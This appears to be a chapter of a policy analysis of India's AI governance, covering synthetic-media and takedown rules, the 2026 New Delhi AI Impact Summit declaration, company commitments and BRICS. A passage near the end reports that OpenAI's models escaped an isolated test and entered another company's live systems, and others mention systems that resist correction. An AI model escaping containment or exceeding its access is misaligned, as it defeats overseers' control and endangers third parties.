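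This approach is reasonable for bias or fraud, where harm shows up early and regulators can adjust, but poor for a system that resists correction, since the first clear evidence could come too late. The guidelines seem to cover this danger. A summary by Lukmaan IAS, a coaching service for civil-service candidates, lists "loss of control" among the risks they identify, which is more direct than anything Modi said in Paris or New Delhi.

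The IndiaAI Safety Institute is supposed to supply the technical expertise. Modi told ANI that India launched it in January 2025, and under the guidelines it does research, drafts standards and tests systems for safety. Its status is a little unclear, because PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government brief from February, still lists it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommend establishing. Modi did not mention the institute in his New Delhi address or at Evian, where he asked other countries to agree on testing frameworks. Published results from a model the institute had tested would have been a good example to cite in either speech.

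### Labels, takedowns and free speech

India has been much firmer about synthetic media. On 10 February 2026 the government issued new rules for online platforms, which took effect ten days later, during the New Delhi summit. The IT ministry (MeitY) explains in *IT Act & Rules* (2026) that they cover audio or visual material that someone has made or altered by computer so that it seems real. Cropping, subtitles and noise reduction don't count.

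Platforms must prevent some kinds of synthetic media, including child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, forged documents, and recordings of statements or events that never happened. They must add a prominent label and permanent metadata to the rest, and may not offer a button that removes the watermark. Large platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. The ministry first wanted labels to cover 10% of an image or of a clip's running time but dropped that requirement, according to Dawn's *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule* (2026).

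This is the clearest case of Modi's words becoming law, but it covers only part of what he fears for children. The definition is limited to sound and images, so it excludes a chatbot that manipulates a child through text.

The free-speech objection is mainly about other changes in the same package, which apply to all unlawful content, AI-made or not. Platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to obey a removal order. Large ones must also use automated tools to find and remove "exactly identical" copies of material the authorities have already ordered removed. Sinha (2026) explains in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* why the source of the orders matters. India's Supreme Court upheld an older blocking law in 2015 because it had narrow grounds and procedural safeguards, including a chance for affected speakers to be heard. Since 2023, federal and state agencies,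 including the police, have been able to send notices over content that breaks any law.

*What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, about 130 times the 41,357 it restricted in the previous six months. Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of identical copies, not more legal requests. The figure is therefore a good measure of how far one decision can now reach, but not of how many decisions officials made.

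The youth wing of the opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government in November. It says Meta blocked birthday greetings, a wedding invitation and other harmless posts that had only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common. A matching tool could produce this pattern without political intent, for instance if an earlier order covered a post with a widely used photograph of him. The effect on the party before next year's state elections would be much the same as if the blocking were deliberate. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the Delhi High Court adjourned the case until 18 January. The legal news site LiveLaw has brought its own challenge after losing videos about Supreme Court hearings.

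The government has a serious argument for speed, since a fake video of a candidate can do its damage in an afternoon. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials say 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. The government also points to safeguards. A removal notice must give reasons and come from a court or a senior officer, and platforms must keep "appropriate human oversight" of their automated tools and review them for accuracy and bias. Vaishnaw told Parliament in December 2025, before the new rules, that the constitutional right to free speech would remain intact, according to Storyboard18's *Government strengthens framework to combat fake news and deep fakes* (2025).

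Critics do not trust these assurances. Jayshree Bajoria of Human Rights Watch says the government has used its internet rules "to target dissent". Her comment appears in the group's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026), which responds to a further draft in April that would treat ordinary users who comment on the news much like registered publishers. The government defended that draft, too, as necessary against misinformation and deepfakes, according to CPJ's *Proposed Indian IT Rules grant government powers to censor independent journalists* (2026).

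The case for fast removal is strongest for intimate images and impersonation, for which the rules set a separate two-hour limit. It is much weaker for other content that an official might call unlawful, because three hours leaves almost no time to question a mistaken order. The rules also do not require anyone to tell the user about an order, although Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports that a High Court has held that notice is essential to natural justice.

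In the summer of 2026 Facebook restricted a selfie video of Modi's, and Meta blamed an error by its AI-powered filters. The Hitavada's *Govt questioning Meta if company following law of land* reports that Meta restored the video and apologised after a parliamentary committee threatened its legal immunity. According to Outlook Business' *India vs Meta Why MeitY Is Demanding Answers on Deepfakes and Algorithms*, IT ministry officials then told Meta that sensitive cases need a "human-in-the-loop" rather than automated detection alone. This is Modi's own principle of human command, which is hard to apply at the speed and scale his government now demands. Instagram's automated systems restricted the political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account that September, and he did not get it back until October.

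## What the New Delhi summit agreed, and the dispute over it

The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was far bigger than the three before it. India admitted 300,000 people, compared with the 100 Britain admitted to Bletchley Park, according to Brookings. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports that at least 20 heads of state and government came. Modi gave the inaugural address, spoke at the leaders' plenary and met company heads at a round table. Tech Policy Press complained that the programme kept presenting the summit as an extension of his "vision".

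The summit was poorly organised. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes closed roads, long queues and entry limits that left the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic speaking to a half-empty hall.

The summit did better at attracting investment. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India within two years. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, lists the largest pledges: $110 billion over seven years from Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm Jio, and $100 billion by 2035 from the Adani Group. Together these exceed $200 billion, but over a much longer period. If both companies spent at a steady pace, they would invest only a little over $50 billion in the first two years, and the rest of Vaishnaw's total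 would have to come from elsewhere. Microsoft's widely reported $50 billion is for the whole Global South by 2030.

### Seven pillars and two verbs

The governments' main product was the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text of about two pages. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), it has seven pillars, each with a general aim and at least one voluntary scheme:

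- On democratising AI resources, the signatories recognise the importance of making AI more affordable, and take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.
- On economic growth and social good, they take note of a Global AI Impact Commons, which would help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.
- On secure and trusted AI, they recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and policy that enables innovation. They also recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks.
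- On science, they take note of a network of research institutions.
- On access for social empowerment, they take note of a platform, still in development, for exchanging lessons.
- On human capital, they take note of principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- On resilience, innovation and efficiency, they underscore the need for energy-efficient AI. They recognise a set of guiding principles and take note of a playbook on infrastructure.

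At the United Nations, "takes note of" means neither approval nor disapproval. The declaration is not a UN document, but the diplomats who negotiated it would know the convention. "Recognize" is slightly more favourable, and the signatories use it for only two of the schemes. Neither verb obliges a government to join or fund anything. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "committed" once, where the governments commit to "advancing our shared aspirations".

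Modi's speeches at the summit did not shape this wording. A draft dated 10 February in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is almost identical to the final text. The same was true in Paris, where Modi was co-chair but France was the host. In New Delhi, his own government proposed the text, and he had set out his main demands on safety in Johannesburg three months earlier. India could have proposed those demands, but either chose not to or dropped them before 10 February.

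### Who endorsed it

Nolan reports that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. Officials were probably still collecting signatories, as the wording had barely changed in eleven days. Vaishnaw had predicted at least 70. The first list had 88 signatories (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Others joined afterwards, so some sources give totals of 89 or 91. The foreign ministry's later list has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

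The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi one, as did China and Russia. This was a diplomatic success for Modi. China's endorsement was slightly surprising, because Perrigo found the Chinese almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 African countries did. Nigeria and South Africa are missing from the list, as is the African Union Commission, which had signed in Paris. The reasons may be mundane, such as slow paperwork. But the limited African support is awkward for Modi, who says that India speaks for the Global South and might have wanted endorsements there most.

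### Modi's demands and the signed text

Modi had asked for much more than the governments endorsed. The table compares seven of his demands with the official text.

| Modi's demand | Where he made it | In the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable access | Paris, 2025 | Yes, but with no money or targets |
| Open-source AI | Paris, 2025 | Partly: open-source applications can help AI spread, "where appropriate" |
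| Human oversight | Johannesburg, 2025 | No |
| Safety by design | Johannesburg, 2025 | No |
| Ban on deepfakes | Johannesburg, 2025 | No |
| Labels on AI content | New Delhi, 2026 | No, unless unnamed "technical solutions" include them |
| Protection of children | New Delhi, 2026 | No |

The declaration includes two of the seven demands, both about spreading AI. Each of the five it omits would have restricted someone, usually a company. It also omits transparency, another term of the global compact that Modi wants, although Nolan's report says the declaration includes it.

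The New Delhi declaration uses the words "security" and "secure" but never "safety" or "safe". The equivalent phrase in Paris included "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". This pillar of the declaration is called "Secure and Trusted AI", although the officials who prepared it belonged to a "Safe and Trusted AI" working group, according to CPPR, a think tank in Kochi.

The change matters because "security" usually refers mainly to protecting a system from attackers, while "safety" means preventing harm, including harm from a system that nobody has attacked. A chatbot may be secure and still encourage a teenager to hurt himself. The signatories mention "trustworthy and robust" AI, which could cover some such harm, but a government that wanted to ignore the problem could endorse the text without embarrassment.

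### What the companies promised

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced a separate set of pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen companies signed, according to CPPR. telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

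The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to test AI better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) adds that companies keep "flexibility" over their tools and methods of evaluation.

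The language promise is close to what Modi asks for when he worries about systems trained on English or urban data. It is more useful than his call for unbiased datasets, because a company that tests its model in Bhojpuri will at least find out how poorly the model performs. The promise about usage could help show whether AI is reducing the number of beginners that IT firms need, which India's training figures don't show. But usage data cover what people ask a model to do, not employers' decisions against hiring, and each company chooses what to release. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published studies of this kind in 2025, so the promise required little new work from them.

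Neither promise deals with dangerous abilities or loss of control. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had made commitments specifically on safety. Perrigo notes that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate on AI risks.

### Why Washington signed

The American delegation endorsed the declaration but rejected the idea behind it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office and led the delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

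He argued that governance should serve the needs of particular people and so must be local. He said international schemes are either symbolic or take away countries' self-determination, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He thinks those countries lack finance and technical skill, so he announced a World Bank fund, new AI programmes at several US finance agencies, and a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers abroad.

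Some of this is persuasive. Large companies can usually afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than small rivals. Unlike the declaration's signatories, Kratsios also presented programmes to address two of the shortages Modi had named in Paris, money and talent.

His promise of independence is harder to believe. He said American companies can build a country's AI infrastructure: "They build it; it's yours." Later American restrictions on foreign users showed that a government can own a data centre and still lose access to the model that runs in it. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, had made this point at the summit, telling delegates that every organisation using AI needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button".

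It is easy to see why Washington could accept the text, which respects national sovereignty, favours industry-led measures and creates no new body with power over anyone. It also leaves out the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had reaffirmed. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) calls this omission "particularly striking", since the UN designed both as central venues for AI governance. Kratsios attacked the Dialogue by name in his speech. India may have dropped the UN references to win American support, though that is a guess, and the 10 February draft already lacked them.

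Brookings suggests that the signature might show some American openness to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher, saying in Dawn that American support "tells you what kind of agenda it is", namely one the AI industry approves of. Both could be right, since Washington may be willing to cooperate only as long as it requires nothing of its companies.

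### The complaint about safety

Kak called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" that would not protect the public. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

The speeches by AI executives make this complaint stronger. According to Perrigo, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, could arrive within five years. Both men have commercial reasons to talk this way. But the governments used this summit to take note of playbooks, and if the two men are even roughly right, they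 had perhaps two to five more summits in which to act.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and longtime AI safety campaigner, was milder. He told Dawn that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and, according to Nolan's report, hoped they would begin a process leading to binding agreements. The summits so far give little support for that hope. Each has added promises, but those on safety have become less demanding. Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt (2026), in *From Safety to Impact*, credit Bletchley Park with safety institutes and a scientific report, and Seoul with a network of those institutes. Paris and New Delhi then moved the agenda towards access and adoption.

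### Police cameras and welfare lists

Rights groups object instead to how governments themselves use AI, which a stricter text on frontier models would not have addressed. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) cites two of the group's own investigations in India. The first, from 2021, examined facial recognition in Hyderabad, and the second, from 2024, found that an automated system in the state of Telangana had shut thousands of people out of support for food, income and housing.

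JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports that Amnesty also wants governments to address predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Amnesty argues that voluntary pledges cannot address such uses and calls for binding prohibitions on technologies incompatible with human rights. The declaration does not mention human rights.

This is the most damaging criticism for Modi personally, because police forces and welfare offices answer to Indian governments, whereas safety advocates mainly want him to press American companies harder. Telangana's system is also the kind of digital tool he praises, one that helps officials target benefits. His demand for human oversight would help if it meant that an official had to check each refusal of benefits and the family could appeal. It would do much less about cameras, because a surveillance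 system can be just as intrusive when an officer supervises it closely.

Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, also objected to the guest list. He says in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) that the event "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments". Companies do need to attend, since they know things about their systems that officials don't. But CPPR notes that civil society and labour leaders had no platform comparable to the chief executives' round table, which India could have given them.

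### Ninety weak signatures or a few strong ones

The Indian government answers most of these critics by pointing to who endorsed the declaration, which its IT ministry described as "a broad-based global consensus". Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, concedes that broad agreement usually means diluted language. But he thinks it a great sign that the United States, China and the EU all endorsed one text, along with both Israel and Iran, and both Russia and Ukraine.

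A text without the United States and China would certainly have an obvious gap. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems in the United States, "a little bit in China", and almost nowhere else. Fifty other governments could therefore agree on strict rules for training such systems without affecting any of them.

Leicht's point also explains why signing was easy. He sees no "forcing function", nothing that obliges the leading powers to coordinate with everyone else. If the United States can safely ignore the other 89 countries, it also risks little by signing to humour them.

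The argument for a smaller, stricter group is that countries can set rules for companies that sell to their customers, wherever those companies develop their models. The EU's AI Act binds American companies that sell in Europe, although Washington never agreed to it. India can also bind American companies, and Meta already has to obey its rules on synthetic media and takedowns. Anthropic said that week that India had become its second-largest market. Several big markets that jointly required safety tests before release would therefore have real leverage, even if the United States didn't sign.

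Companies might release their best models late in those markets or not at all. That would be a serious problem for a country whose first demand is access, which may be why Modi has not tried this approach. The risk is less serious for a rule that is easy to comply with, such as a common testing standard.

The schemes attached to the declaration drew much less support than the declaration itself. By CPPR's count, 22 countries signed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, 22 endorsed the Trusted AI Commons and 24 endorsed the principles on retraining. Although all of these are voluntary, about three-quarters of the declaration's 90 countries stayed out of each. The United States did not endorse the Commons.

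Breadth of support probably matters less than either side assumes. The Bletchley declaration was also non-binding and had only 29 signatories, but it led to institutes whose staff test models. New Delhi's nearest equivalent is the Trusted AI Commons, which is meant to hold evaluation tools, auditing methods and guides to red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. CPPR says that India will host a small secretariat, a steering group will meet twice a year, and volunteers will supply the material. A health ministry that cannot afford its own testing laboratory could benefit from this. But the February figures cover only endorsements and don't measure how many tools have been shared or systems tested, and a collection that relies on volunteers can easily become outdated.

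### From the BRICS summit to Geneva

Modi had another chance to shape a joint text on AI in September 2026, when he chaired the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. On 12 September, the group's leaders adopted a separate statement, also called the New Delhi Declaration, in which they recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*).

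Mithun MK (2026) writes in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that the leaders also called for safety, security and access, especially for the Global South, but proposed no restraint on frontier development. He thinks India wasted the opportunity. By then, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed slower progress, and OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered another company's live systems. He wants a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed capability levels that would trigger more tests or a halt.

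BRICS was an odd place to get this, since the United States, which governs the American companies he has in mind, is not a member. A statement that included China would still have been useful, because the usual American argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down.

At the summit, Modi himself emphasized the need for equal participation in setting international rules for AI and other critical technologies. He said the Global South should be a "rule shaper" instead of a "rule follower", according to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026). He had been unusually well placed to shape a rule in February, but the text his government produced contains no rules.

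More practically, he also proposed that BRICS keep a digital record of who is responsible for each decision, its deadline and its progress, so that initiatives do not fade when the presidency changes hands. The AI summits have the same problem, and a similar public record for the Trusted AI Commons and the other February schemes would cost India very little.

The Geneva summit, whose motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports a planned cost of nearly six million francs and a rule that sponsors must have no influence.

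The Swiss have kept Modi's main theme and want to stress participation by everyone, including developing countries. They also seem more willing to name dangers. At the first UN Global Dialogue in July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries and asked that AI be firmly anchored in human rights. In La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he lists arbitrary surveillance and disinformation among the threats that governments must acknowledge. It may be difficult to get both the United States and China to sign a text that includes either. The United Arab Emirates is to host the summit after Geneva, in 2028, according to The National (2026).
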